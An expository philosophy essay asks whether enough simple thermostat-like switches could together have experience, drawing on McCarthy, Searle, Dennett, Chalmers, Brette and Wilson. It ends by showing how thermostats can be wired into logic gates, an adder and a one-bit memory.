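# Thermostats, takeoff speed and consciousness: can enough simple components make a mind?

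## The argument and the terms it uses

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off to keep that temperature near a chosen value. Philosophers of mind use it as a limiting case, a system that takes in information and acts on it but has almost no inner structure. Few people believe that a thermostat feels warm or cold. Some argue that a great many thermostats would also feel nothing, however they were connected, and that the same holds for any machine whose parts only sense and switch. Others reply that consciousness requires a minimum complexity, as an aircraft requires a minimum speed to take off, so its absence from a small device does not show that a large one would lack it. The dispute bears on which animals have experiences and whether a machine could have any.

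### How a thermostat works

Many older household thermostats contain a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms or cools, and the bending opens or closes an electrical contact that controls the furnace. Newer models use an electronic sensor, but both kinds perform the same three functions. A sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares the reading with the temperature the owner has chosen (the set point), and a switch turns the furnace on or off accordingly.

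Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes such a device on a cold morning. The air outside is at 50°F, and at 6 a.m. the set point rises from 55°F to 65°F. The room is now too cold, so the gas valve opens and the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it. When the temperature is slightly above 65°F, the furnace shuts off and the well-insulated house cools slowly. When the temperature drops slightly below 65°F, the furnace lights again and the cycle repeats. The small gap between the two switching temperatures keeps the furnace from turning on and off rapidly.

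All this depends on the furnace's effect coming back to the sensor. Engineers call this feedback, and negative feedback when the returning signal reduces the error, as it does here. In the simplest models, the signal inside the thermostat travels one way, from sensor to switch, and the air of the room completes the loop. In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette makes this point to a reader who had described the thermostat as purely feedforward, meaning that signals pass through it in only one direction. Brette replies that this description is not quite right once one counts the thermostat's coupling to its surroundings.

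The thermostat entered theory through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals that took shape in the 1940s. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared it with a railway signal tower, where a signalman moves levers and watches indicators that show whether the switches and signals have followed. The thermostat forms the same kind of feedback loop without a person. Wiener also compared it with the nervous system. He likened the violent temperature swings that a badly designed thermostat can cause in a house to the tremor of a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand overshoots a cigarette first on one side and then on the other. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* uses the thermostat to show how simple a mechanism can be and still produce negative feedback.

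Later writers on the mind valued the thermostat mainly because it is easy to understand. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy granted that we can understand a thermostat without speaking of beliefs. He chose it for that reason, since such a simple case shows exactly what speaking of beliefs adds. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers describes the thermostat as an almost maximally simple information-processing system. He uses "information" in the sense of Claude Shannon's communication theory, where a state carries information because it is one of several possible states, regardless of what anyone takes it to mean. Chalmers's thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action. A thermostat that controls only a heater needs just two states, which a single bit can represent.

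### Phenomenal consciousness

The word "consciousness" has several meanings. Here it means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) supplied the standard formula: an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Nagel warns that "like" refers to how things are for the subject, not to a comparison. A toothache or the look of a red wall is an experience in this sense. By contrast, there is nothing it is like to be a table or a tree, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. None of this is a definition that one could apply to an unfamiliar object. The philosopher Ned Block says that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness in any remotely non-circular way, and that the history of reductive definitions should lead us not to expect such a definition.

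Experience differs from intelligence. Nagel points out that one could describe a robot as having all of a person's functional states, and behaving like a person, while supposing that it experienced nothing. Experience also differs from self-awareness. A mouse may have little sense of itself and no habit of introspection, yet it seems quite plausible that there is something it is like to be a mouse. Chalmers suspects that people who doubt this have often confused experience with self-awareness.

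The argument about many thermostats concerns feeling, which is separate from belief. McCarthy is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, because this state arises from observation and leads to action that serves a goal. His criteria do not include feeling, and he prefers to ascribe mental qualities one at a time instead of bundling them into a single concept of mind. A person can therefore accept that a thermostat believes the room is cold without accepting that it feels cold, or the reverse.

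### Functionalism, panpsychism and the explanatory gap

Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of what causes it, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it leads to, regardless of what it is made of. In an early essay, *Consciousness and Cognition*, Chalmers describes the mind on this view as a causal structure that one could duplicate in quite different materials, perhaps including computers. Functionalists disagree about how tight the link to experience is. *Function and Phenomenology* argues that experience is identical to certain brain processes rather than something that arises from them. Chalmers defends a weaker position, which he calls nonreductive functionalism. It holds that the right organisation brings experience with it as a matter of natural law, but that experience is something beyond the organisation itself.

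Panpsychism is the view that experience, in some simple form, is a basic and widespread feature of matter. A panpsychist can agree that thermostats have no thoughts and still hold that some very simple experience accompanies their changes of state. Chalmers takes the view seriously without endorsing it. He also notes that it leaves open how large minds relate to small ones, since a complex experience need not be the sum of simpler experiences in the parts.

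The explanatory gap is the apparent failure of any account of physical processes to explain why experience accompanies them. Joseph Levine used the term as the title of an essay, which Weisberg and Rosenthal (2022) include in their anthology *Consciousness*. Scientists explain behaviour by putting mechanisms together, but Chalmers observes in Edge's *The Language of Mind* that this method does not seem to address why the processing feels like something from the inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* adds that even a complete physical description of a creature appears to leave open whether it is conscious. On the identity view in *Function and Phenomenology*, there is no such question to answer, because nothing extra came into being to explain.

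### The objection from addition

Call a component thermostat-like if it takes in a signal, switches its output accordingly, and does nothing else that matters. The objection from addition then runs:

1. A single thermostat-like unit has no experience.
2. Adding more such units, and connecting them, does not produce experience where there was none.
3. Therefore no system that consists only of thermostat-like units has experience, however many it contains.

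Applying this conclusion to a computer or brain requires the further premise that it consists only of such units.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which people accept for different reasons. One reason is that if no unit has any experience, and a whole can have only what its parts have, then the whole has no experience either. On this part-to-whole reading, the order of assembly doesn't matter, and a billion units assembled at once would lack experience just as two would.

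The step-by-step reading assumes that adding one switch is too small a change to turn a system that feels nothing into one that feels something. It makes no general claim about what wholes get from their parts. The argument has two premises about S(n), a system of n units. The first is that S(1) has no experience. The second is that, for every n, if S(n) has no experience, then S(n + 1) has none. It follows that S(n) has no experience for any n. The argument has the form of mathematical induction, and also of the sorites argument, in which a heap of sand never seems to stop being a heap as someone takes away one grain at a time.

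The explanatory reading is that no amount of switching explains feeling. A description of sensing and switching explains what a system does. A larger system needs a longer description of the same kind, and if the short description did not explain why there is any experience, the long one will not either. Chalmers argues this way in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. Lloyd, a philosopher, had offered a small artificial neural network as a model of consciousness. Chalmers compared it to a thermostat, saying that both take an input, transform it and produce an output, and that a few extra units hardly seem to matter. He expected some readers to respond by building more complex models, but he thought this would miss the point because a more complex model of processing gives "just more of the same".

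The explanatory reading leads to a different conclusion from the other two because it concerns what we can explain, whereas statement 3 concerns what exists. Chalmers accepts the explanatory point but rejects statement 3. His nonreductive functionalism allows a system of simple parts to have experience if it is organised in the right way, even if nobody can explain why.

### The threshold reply

The threshold reply accepts that a thermostat has no experience and denies that addition must always leave things as they were. (A panpsychist would dispute the objection's premise 1 instead.) In the same form, it runs:

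1. Some properties belong only to systems above a certain minimum of complexity, and are wholly absent below it.
2. Experience is one of these properties.
3. A single thermostat, or a small group of them, falls below the minimum.
4. Therefore the absence of experience in a thermostat does not show that a large system of similar units has none.

Tying experience to a minimum of complexity could mean that complexity is necessary, so no system below the minimum has experience, or that it is sufficient, so every system above the minimum does. Fuel, for example, is necessary for a fire but not sufficient, since a woodpile can sit for years without burning. If complexity is only necessary, statement 4 still follows, but a system of a trillion thermostats might have no experience. Concluding that it does have experience requires either the claim that complexity is sufficient or a further condition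 that the system also meets.

Nagel allows in a footnote that perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences, which is a version of the sufficiency claim. He adds that if this is true, nobody could discover it merely by analysing the concept of experience.

The claim that consciousness requires complexity also needs an explanation. In the *Commentary on Dan Lloyd*, Chalmers draws a comparison with life. Living things must be complex because adaptation and reproduction require it, so their complexity matters only for the role it plays. If consciousness needs complexity, that will also be because complexity makes some further property possible, which he finds hard to identify.

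### Three senses of complexity

"Complexity" can mean the number of parts in a system, the number of connections between them, or how those connections are organised. These three meanings can be distinguished even in a system of ten switches.

Suppose first that the ten switches are on separate walls, with no connections between them. Together they can be in 1,024 combinations of on and off, but the state of one does not affect any other.

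Now suppose nine wires connect the ten switches in a row, so that at each tick of a clock every switch after the first copies the state that the switch before it had one tick earlier. If the first switch is turned on for a single tick, the "on" state moves down the row, reaches the tenth switch nine ticks later, and disappears at the next tick. The state of the row therefore depends only on the last ten inputs.

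Finally, a tenth wire from the last switch back to the first replaces the outside input. The same pulse now returns to its starting point every ten ticks and keeps circulating for as long as the hardware lasts. The loop has the same number of parts as the row, with ten connections instead of nine. But its organisation is very different, because only the loop can preserve the effects of its past activity indefinitely.

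Control engineers make a related distinction between open-loop systems, which act without measuring the result, and closed-loop systems, which measure the result and use it to adjust what they do. Pearson gives the example of a car's cruise control set for 65 miles per hour. With an open-loop controller, the car slows by 5 miles per hour on a hill with a 1% grade. With a controller that reads the speedometer and corrects the throttle, it slows by only about a twentieth of a mile per hour on the same hill.

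Organisation involves much more than having a loop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant argued in 1787 that consciousness requires more than a succession of associated ideas, and that it must at least be the experience of a self in an objective world ordered by space, time and causality. On this view, adding more ideas would not be enough without that structure.

What the threshold reply commits a person to depends on which of the three senses they choose. If the minimum is a number of parts, a big enough warehouse of unconnected thermostats would reach it. If it is a number of connections, the warehouse would not reach it, but a long enough row of switches would. Only a minimum set by the kind of organisation could exclude every row, however long, and admit some loops.

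## A single thermostat: does it have beliefs or experience?

The instructions for an electric blanket once warned owners not to put the control on a radiator, because it would "think" the whole room was hot and turn the blanket down. McCarthy (1983) quotes the warning in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* and says the manufacturer was probably right to use the word, since it would help some users. He had already argued in 1979 that such talk can be legitimate, though most people would call it a figure of speech. The dispute that followed was only about belief, and Chalmers later raised the question of feeling.

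### When a machine counts as believing something

McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it. An ascription can be legitimate without being useful. Beliefs are easiest to ascribe to a thermostat, but ascribing them helps most with systems that we understand poorly. Even a programmer with a complete listing of a program may be unable to observe its state at a given moment, and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly to be useful.

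McCarthy considers a function B(s, p), which is true when a machine in state s counts as believing the sentence p. He gives several criteria for judging the whole assignment of beliefs, rather than a single test. The beliefs should include their own obvious consequences, be as consistent as possible, and change in reasonable ways, for example in response to observation. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If it makes assertions, it should believe them, unless it has a goal that involves lying. Some machines may also need beliefs about their own beliefs. Finally, a smaller set of beliefs is better than a larger one that accounts for the same behaviour, so a stone, which neither changes nor does anything, has no beliefs.

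McCarthy's thermostat leaves the heat as it is when the temperature is within a degree of the set point. He assigns it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, for the room to be OK. These beliefs are consistent and meet his criteria for observation and action, but the thermostat does no reasoning and communicates only commands. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy also sees no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence stating its belief belongs to our language.

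McCarthy admits that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat has modest intellectual benefit, but he sees more benefit for thermostats as a class. They measure temperature by different mechanisms, yet the same three beliefs describe them all. Ascribing beliefs can also help to organise a search for faults. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve had stuck.

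### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's claim showed how far some AI researchers had lost sight of their subject. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He asserts, openly without argument, that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that denies this is false.

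Searle also argues that a real belief has content that the world may or may not match, and that it can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational. He does not think that a "hunk of metal on the wall" is even a candidate for such states. In his view, we say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature because our tools extend our own purposes, which makes it natural to describe them in mental terms. If thermostats, telephones and light switches all literally had beliefs, he argues, mind would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could not explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, as it is supposed to do.

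In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy answered that he had never claimed all machinery has beliefs. Ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when someone's knowledge about it is best expressed that way, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, an adult can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will understand what happens to the furnace. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs arithmetic to count a set with one member, but the number system works better if it includes 1. In his 1983 article, the thermostat corresponds to one and a stone to zero.

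This deals with the light switches but doesn't resolve a deeper disagreement. Searle holds that the difference between mental and non-mental systems must lie in the systems themselves. McCarthy's test depends on what someone knows and how best to express it, so a thermostat might count as having beliefs for a child but not for a heating engineer.

Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a lecture for BBC Radio 4, recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named the same three as before, with "just right" in place of "OK". Searle argued against him that a program only has rules for handling symbols by their form, whereas thoughts are about things, and such rules do not supply what the symbols are about. That argument concerns programs, and an old thermostat with a metal strip does not run one in the ordinary sense. Searle's further claim is more relevant here.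 He held that causal connections with the world do not help either, unless some mind represents them, and a thermostat's only connection with the temperature of the room is causal.

### The simplest believer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that thermostats have minimal beliefs, and he has an answer to the worry about observers. McCarthy's 1983 article describes the three attitudes Dennett distinguishes. A person can predict what a system will do from its physical parts, from the purpose of its design, or from the beliefs and goals it would be rational for it to act on. Someone who sets an alarm clock relies on its design and need not know whether it contains gears or circuits. Dennett calls predicting from beliefs and goals the intentional stance.

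For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. It does not work in any interesting sense for a lectern, because saying that the lectern wants to stay where it is predicts only what we already knew. The stance does predict a thermostat's behaviour correctly, although anyone who understands the mechanism can do without it. A thermostat is therefore about the simplest believer there could be.

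A thermostat's beliefs have very little content. Someone could connect the same control mechanism to a water tank or a train, where it would regulate the water level or the speed, so nothing inside it makes its states about heat. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, some facts about geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and makes its states more definitely about temperature. Dennett finds no point at which it suddenly changes from a mere mechanism to something that represents the world. If he is right, an argument like the objection from addition fails for belief, because the simplest unit already has a little belief and further connections produce more.

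In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett sympathises with most of this but thinks Dennett should not have extended it to the thermostat. He proposes a "unity condition": we may explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if doing so brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He describes an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. A simple trigger explains this behaviour, because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. Another animal finds food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. All these episodes have in common is that the animal does something likely to get it food.

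A thermostat, like the animal with the tentacles, fails Bennett's condition, which requires variety in what a single device does. McCarthy was right that the same beliefs describe thermostats with different mechanisms, but this shows that one description fits many devices, not that any one of them behaves in varied ways. Bennett's account seems the best of the four. It explains why talk of belief is natural for a dog and strained for a thermostat, a difference Searle asserted without explaining. It also makes the difference a matter of degree, while allowing that some things have no beliefs at all.

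### From people down to thermostats

In the last part of *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers supposes that a thermostat does not think, learn or want anything, and asks whether it might still have experience. This is almost the reverse of McCarthy's position. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* (Wilson, 2018) quotes the central passages. Chalmers assumes that fish have experience, then considers slugs, simple neural networks and finally thermostats, and asks where on this scale consciousness should "wink out".

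The *Commentary on Dan Lloyd* contains a fuller version of the descent, in which Chalmers considers possible requirements for experience and rejects them one by one. The ability to report an experience cannot be necessary, because dogs and cats cannot report theirs and we reasonably suppose they have them. The ability to think about an experience may not be necessary either, because people seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about it, and a dog might see perfectly well with no concept of seeing.

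If neither ability is necessary, it is hard to say why dogs should have experience and mice or flies should not. A fly has no language, few concepts if any, and perhaps no idea of itself, but Chalmers does not see why experience should need these. The essential features of the processes behind human colour vision seem to him to be that they distinguish some things from others and make the result available for controlling behaviour, which very simple systems can also do. Opinions already differ about animals this simple. In *The Weirdness of the World*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel devotes a chapter to whether there is something it is like to be a garden snail, and leaves open whether consciousness is common or rare in the universe.

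After the simplest animals, Chalmers considers artificial networks. Lloyd had discussed NETtalk, a network that learned to convert English spelling into speech sounds, and had proposed that the distinctions such a system makes should correspond in structure to distinctions in our own world. Chalmers points out that a thermostat meets this requirement, since it distinguishes hot from cold. Unlike NETtalk, it doesn't spread each piece of information over many units so that several pieces overlap in the same place. A "superthermostat" with two units could do this, but Chalmers doubts that it is necessary for experience. He imagines a damaged creature that can now distinguish only hot from cold, but would still have a very simple experience.

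Chalmers wrote the commentary partly in fun. He says that either Lloyd's reasoning contains a deep insight or something has gone terribly wrong with it, and he suspects there is some truth in both. By the end he claims only that it seems "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat. In the book, he goes slightly further, calling experience in thermostats "one reasonable way for things to go" and saying that anyone who finds the idea crazy should explain why.

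The descent is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on whether Chalmers considered all the plausible requirements for experience. He makes a good case that report, introspection and language are not what separates a thermostat from an animal, but something else might. There could also be a point at which experience stops, even if no point is obvious. The damaged creature can no longer distinguish much, but it still has a brain, and presumably a memory and a body that it can feel. The example therefore shows at most that an experience can have very simple content, and leaves open whether something with very simple machinery could have one.

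### What complexity would have to do

Chalmers argues that complexity matters only through the role it plays in a system. Anyone who says that a thermostat is too simple to have experience therefore has to name something that complexity makes possible, and that a mouse has (and a fly, if flies have experience) but a thermostat lacks. Report and introspection would require a fair amount of complexity, but Chalmers has already dropped them as requirements. The remaining abilities, telling things apart and acting on the difference, need only one switch. He found nothing else suitable. The objections of Brette and Wilson can both be read as attempts to supply what is missing.

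Chalmers also holds that a more complex model would not narrow the explanatory gap. He draws his reasons from Lloyd's concession that NETtalk has no experience. Lloyd claimed only that the network is a model of experience. Chalmers finds this seemingly more modest claim harder to believe than the claim that the network is conscious, because a model of experience has to explain experience, while a network could conceivably have experience without helping anyone understand why.

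NETtalk could help to explain how a system tells things apart and uses the difference. It might even represent the structure of an experience. A person looking at a Tudor cottage experiences many aspects of it at once, and the overlapping information in a network is a plausible basis for this. But the comparison works only if the structure of experience follows the structure of processing, and that assumption takes the existence of experience for granted. A network a thousand times larger could represent a much richer experience, but the comparison would depend on the same assumption.

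This is a limit on explanation, and it does not rule out a threshold. Researchers might find out what role complexity plays and use it to say which animals have experience, without knowing why a system that meets the condition feels anything. The threshold reply only needs an account of the role complexity plays, which researchers do not yet have.

### What would be having the experience?

Brette thinks that a thermostat is not conscious, but he agrees with Chalmers that intuition cannot settle the matter. Unlike Searle, he would not reject a theory for ascribing consciousness to unlikely things, and he considers it circular to say that biology has shown that only brains are conscious.

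One of Brette's complaints is that integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, gives no sensible account of what counts as a conscious subject, meaning the thing that has the experience. If parts of a conscious system were also conscious, one brain would contain an infinite number of minds. Chalmers's descent faces the same difficulty. It is clear enough what would have the experience in the case of a dog, but with a thermostat it could be the metal strip, the strip and the switch together, or the whole loop, including the furnace and the air in the room. Brette leaves open whether the thermostat and the room might have experience as a coupled system.

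Chalmers might avoid having to decide where the subject begins and ends. In a passage that Wilson quotes, he extends the idea to rocks and electrons and says that the experiences need not belong to the rock or electron, but may be "somehow associated with it". He could say the same of thermostats. But Nagel explains experience as there being something it is like to *be* a certain organism. If nothing has the experience, his formula no longer applies, and it becomes unclear what Chalmers is proposing.

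Brette also argues from the television comedy *Bewitched*, in which Samantha twitches her nose and everyone else freezes. When she unfreezes them, they have noticed nothing. Brette thinks they clearly had no experience while frozen, and concludes that nothing in a fixed state can have any. A thermostat stays in the same state most of the time, but it does switch occasionally, and its metal strip bends continuously as the room warms. At most, the example shows that a thermostat has no experience during its steady periods.

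To explore what a conscious thermostat would find in its world, Brette imagines a tiny scientist inside the device who can observe only a signal that is either on or off, and whose action follows automatically from the signal. Without a memory, which an ordinary thermostat lacks, the scientist could not even notice that the signal alternates regularly. If the scientist had a memory and could choose when to heat, it could discover that heating changes the signal after a delay, and that the signal later changes back after a time that depends on how long the heating lasted. From such regularities it could form something like a concept of temperature. A single switch lacks both memory and free action, which are good candidates for the role that Chalmers could not identify.

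Brette also argues that the thermostat has no access to temperature. If someone replaced the sensor with a random number generator, the rest of the device would work the same way, so only an outside observer can connect its state with the warmth of the room. Dennett relied on much the same fact when he imagined the mechanism attached to a water tank. One reader replied to Brette that an electric current in the visual cortex makes a person see a flash without any light. An experience can therefore occur without its normal link to the world. Brette has good grounds for saying that a thermostat is not aware of temperature, but it might still have an experience that is not of anything outside it.

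Brette's most general objection is that Chalmers should never have put brains and thermostats on the same scale. The scale ranks systems by how they process information in Shannon's sense, which Brette thinks exists only for an observer who can compare a system's states with the world. The brain has only its own signals. He suggests that it builds models of them, much as a scientist builds models from observations and experiments. If so, the series from dogs to mice to flies may be one of simpler and simpler models, and a thermostat does not belong in it because it has no model, which would be a difference of organisation rather than size. This argument depends on Brette's tentative hypothesis about brains, and someone would still have to show that a fly's brain also builds models.

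### Consciousness as something animals use

Wilson attributes experience to simpler creatures than many people would. She thinks it is probably widespread among animals such as earthworms, which have to avoid drowning, freezing and drying out, and bees, which learn, remember threats and solve unfamiliar problems. But she holds that consciousness belongs to living things that move and protect themselves, and she doubts that corals feel pain, since they are fixed to the sea floor and could not escape whatever hurt them. She answers Chalmers's challenge by saying that it is crazy to suppose a thermostat could be conscious, because "it is stuck to the wall".

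The serious argument behind this is about evolution. Some activities are hard to automate, such as learning a new skill, acting against habit, or dealing with an unexpected event. Wilson proposes that conscious animals manage these more efficiently than unconscious machinery could, because the machinery would need too much energy and too many parts. She finds support in blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage respond to things they do not consciously see. Such a patient can post a letter in a horizontal or a vertical mailbox, but does not know what to do when both are present. This suggests that consciousness helps an animal choose between possible actions. If it evolved for this purpose, it would be very surprising to find it in a thermostat, which never has to choose.

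Chalmers anticipated the objection that a thermostat is not alive. He grants that it isn't, but says it is hard to see why that should make a difference in principle. Wilson gives a reason why animals came to be conscious, but this doesn't show that nothing else could be. She considers this objection herself, noting that fireflies evolved the ability to produce light, but stars and light bulbs produce it too. She replies that an artificial device might be conscious if it copied the relevant features of animals, including sense organs and a unified nervous system. This is a reasonable concession, but it means she can exclude the thermostat only because it lacks those features, and not merely because it was made in a factory.

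Wilson's example of weight causes more trouble for her argument. Weight is useful to animals because it keeps them on the ground, but natural selection did not create it and has only adjusted how much each species has. A panpsychist can likewise say that everything has some experience and that evolution has shaped it in animals. Wilson needs to show that experience is more like wings than weight. Blindsight counts in her favour, because damage to a small part of the brain can take away conscious sight, as one would expect if seeing depended on special machinery. The panpsychist could still answer that the damage breaks up a complex experience and leaves simpler ones behind, and it is hard to think of an observation that would rule this out.

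Wilson also explains how thermostats came to be considered candidates for experience. Chalmers argues from the idea of a zombie, an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. If zombies are possible, a human brain is not sufficient for experience. A brain could still be necessary, as Wilson rightly points out, but people can mistakenly conclude that it isn't and that almost anything could have experience. She also thinks we can reject a conscious thermostat without first closing the explanatory gap, because our failure to explain why brains produce experience is not evidence that other things have it.

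### How safe is the first premise?

The objection from addition begins with the premise that a single thermostat-like unit has no experience. That premise is probably true. Chalmers has no evidence that thermostats have experience, and Brette and Wilson name several things that animals have and thermostats lack. But nobody has proved that experience requires any of these things, so the premise is less certain than the objection makes it seem.

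Suppose a thermostat has no experience because it has no memory, cannot choose between actions, and has no model of its own signals. A system of switches need not have these limits. The loop of ten switches described earlier can already preserve a pulse, which is a very simple memory. These reasons make the first premise plausible, but they also cast doubt on the second, that adding and connecting units never produces experience.

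Someone might instead accept the first premise because they think no amount of switching could ever be a feeling. That view would also establish the second premise, but the thermostat example adds no support, since it only applies the general view to the smallest case. Someone could also treat the thermostat's lack of experience as Searle treats its lack of belief, as a plain fact that any theory must accept. That position is defensible for one thermostat, but without a reason for the fact, we can't tell whether it would still hold for a thousand of them wired together.

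## Many thermostats wired together

In 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the psychologist Alison Gopnik discussed whether people should care for machines as they care for children, in *Developing AI Like Raising Kids*, an episode of the podcast Human Centered. Chiang said he was very sceptical of current approaches to AI, which seemed to him to rest on the idea that "if you just cobbled together enough thermostats, then you get a person".

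A person is more than something that has experiences. In another part of the conversation, quoted in Kottke's *Raising Artificial Intelligences Like Children*, Chiang says that making a person takes several hundred thousand hours of effort, and that companies benefit from this work without paying for it. So he may have meant partly that thermostats have had no upbringing. But if his remark is applied to experience, it is the shortest form of the objection from addition. Much of that objection's appeal comes from the idea that a whole cannot have a property that all its parts lack.

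### When a whole takes after its parts

Sometimes that thought is correct. If every part of a desk is wooden, the desk is wooden. Twelve five-pound bricks weigh sixty pounds however they are arranged, and if each brick weighed nothing, so would the stack. But the same reasoning fails for life, because a living cat is made of atoms that are not alive.

Logicians call the faulty inference the fallacy of composition. *Distributive Fallacy*, a Palomar College teaching page, explains that reasoning from parts to whole becomes a mistake when the property is emergent, meaning that the whole has it because of how the parts interact. A machine whose parts are all in perfect order still won't run if someone has assembled it wrongly or used a carburettor from a different car.

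*The fallacies of Composition and Division Revisited* separates sound inferences from faulty ones by whether a property is absolute or relative and whether it depends on structure. "Wooden" is absolute and doesn't depend on structure, so a desk made of wooden parts is wooden. "Light" is relative, and a thousand light bricks make a heavy load. "Alive" depends on structure, since a cat's atoms in a heap would not be alive.

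The part-to-whole reading of the objection assumes that experience adds up like weight, so parts with none make a whole with none. But a human brain consists of cells, which consist of molecules. If experience worked like weight, the brain could have it only if some of those parts already had a little. Panpsychists may accept this, but they reject the objection's first premise anyway. A dualist could say that experience belongs to a soul, which is not part of the brain. Anyone else who thinks that molecules feel nothing and people feel something already accepts that experience, like life, can belong to a whole whose parts lack it.

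This removes one reason to believe the objection's conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Most arrangements of a cat's atoms are not alive, and perhaps no arrangement of thermostats has experience.

### Dennett's calculator

Dennett made fun of a similar argument in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He was answering Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. The man understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. Dennett thought the story persuades people only because they fail to imagine how complex such a program would have to be. If complexity made no difference, he wrote, Searle could have simply held up a pocket calculator, pointed out that it doesn't know Chinese, and added that every possible computer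 is only a bigger calculator, so none of them could know Chinese either.

He made the same point about the brain. Someone could say that one small bit of brain activity doesn't understand Chinese, that the bigger bit it belongs to doesn't either, and continue until nothing in the brain is left to do the understanding. Gordon Swobe objected on a philosophy mailing list, in a message that SWM (2010) quotes, that this argument applies to the brain only if the brain is hardware running software. That is a fair defence of Searle, who thought that brains have powers that programs lack. But it means that the argument against computers rests on a claim about programs, which would apply equally to a calculator and a supercomputer, and not on the step from small systems to large ones.

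Dennett's parody gives a good reason to distrust intuitions about very large systems, but no reason to think that a giant calculator would understand Chinese. The calculator is also an easier case than the thermostat. Understanding Chinese involves abilities, and the extra complexity would have fairly clear uses, such as storing a vocabulary, applying a grammar and keeping track of who did what in a story. Nobody has yet said what the extra complexity would do to produce experience, which was Chalmers's complaint.

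### Logic gates made of thermostats

How thermostats affect one another determines what a group of them can do. An ordinary thermostat controls a heater that warms the thermostat's own sensor. Suppose instead that each sensor is in its own small box in a 40°F shed, and that each thermostat controls a heater in another thermostat's box. Every thermostat is set to 65°F, and a single heater warms a box to 90°F.

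When the first thermostat's heater is on, it warms the second thermostat's sensor, so the second thermostat turns its own heater off. When the first heater is off, the second box cools to 40°F and the second thermostat turns its heater on. The second thermostat always does the opposite of the first, which makes it a NOT gate.

A box can also contain two heaters, each controlled by a different thermostat. One heater brings the box to 90°F and both bring it to 140°F. Since one is enough to warm the sensor past 65°F, the thermostat in that box turns on the heater it controls only when both heaters in the box are off, which makes it a NOR gate.

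It helps that a thermostat is a switch. Whether the box is at 90°F or 140°F, the heater it controls is fully off, and a draught that cools the box by a few degrees doesn't affect the heater. Each heater also has its own power supply, so the signal doesn't fade as it passes along a chain. Small errors disappear at each stage instead of accumulating, so a large circuit can work as reliably as a small one.

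Five such thermostats can add. Two outside switches, A and B, can each run heaters in several boxes, with "on" standing for 1 and "off" for 0. Both switches run heaters in the box of thermostat 1, only A runs one in the box of thermostat 2, and only B runs one in the box of thermostat 3. Thermostats 2 and 3 run heaters in the box of thermostat 4, and thermostats 1 and 4 run heaters in the box of thermostat 5. Once the temperatures settle, thermostats 4 and 5 show the sum of A and B as a two-digit binary number.

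| A | B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (twos) | 5 (ones) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | on | on | on | off | off | 0 |
| on | off | off | off | on | off | on | 1 |
| off | on | off | on | off | off | on | 1 |
| on | on | off | off | off | on | off | 2 |

None of these five thermostats can add by itself, and all are the same model. If someone connected them in a row, each warming the next, the last would show the opposite of the input.

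Two thermostats, P and Q, can also store one bit if each one's heater warms the other's sensor. When P's heater is on, Q's sensor is warm and Q's heater stays off. That leaves P's sensor cold, so P's heater stays on. The reverse, with Q on and P off, is equally stable. Someone can change the pair from the first state to the second by running an extra heater in P's box until P switches off, Q's box cools down and Q's heater comes on. Q then keeps P's sensor warm, so the pair stays in its new state after the extra heater goes off. A second extra heater, in Q's box, can change it back. Brette's imaginary scientist, alone inside one thermostat, had no memory, but adding a second thermostat is enough to supply one.

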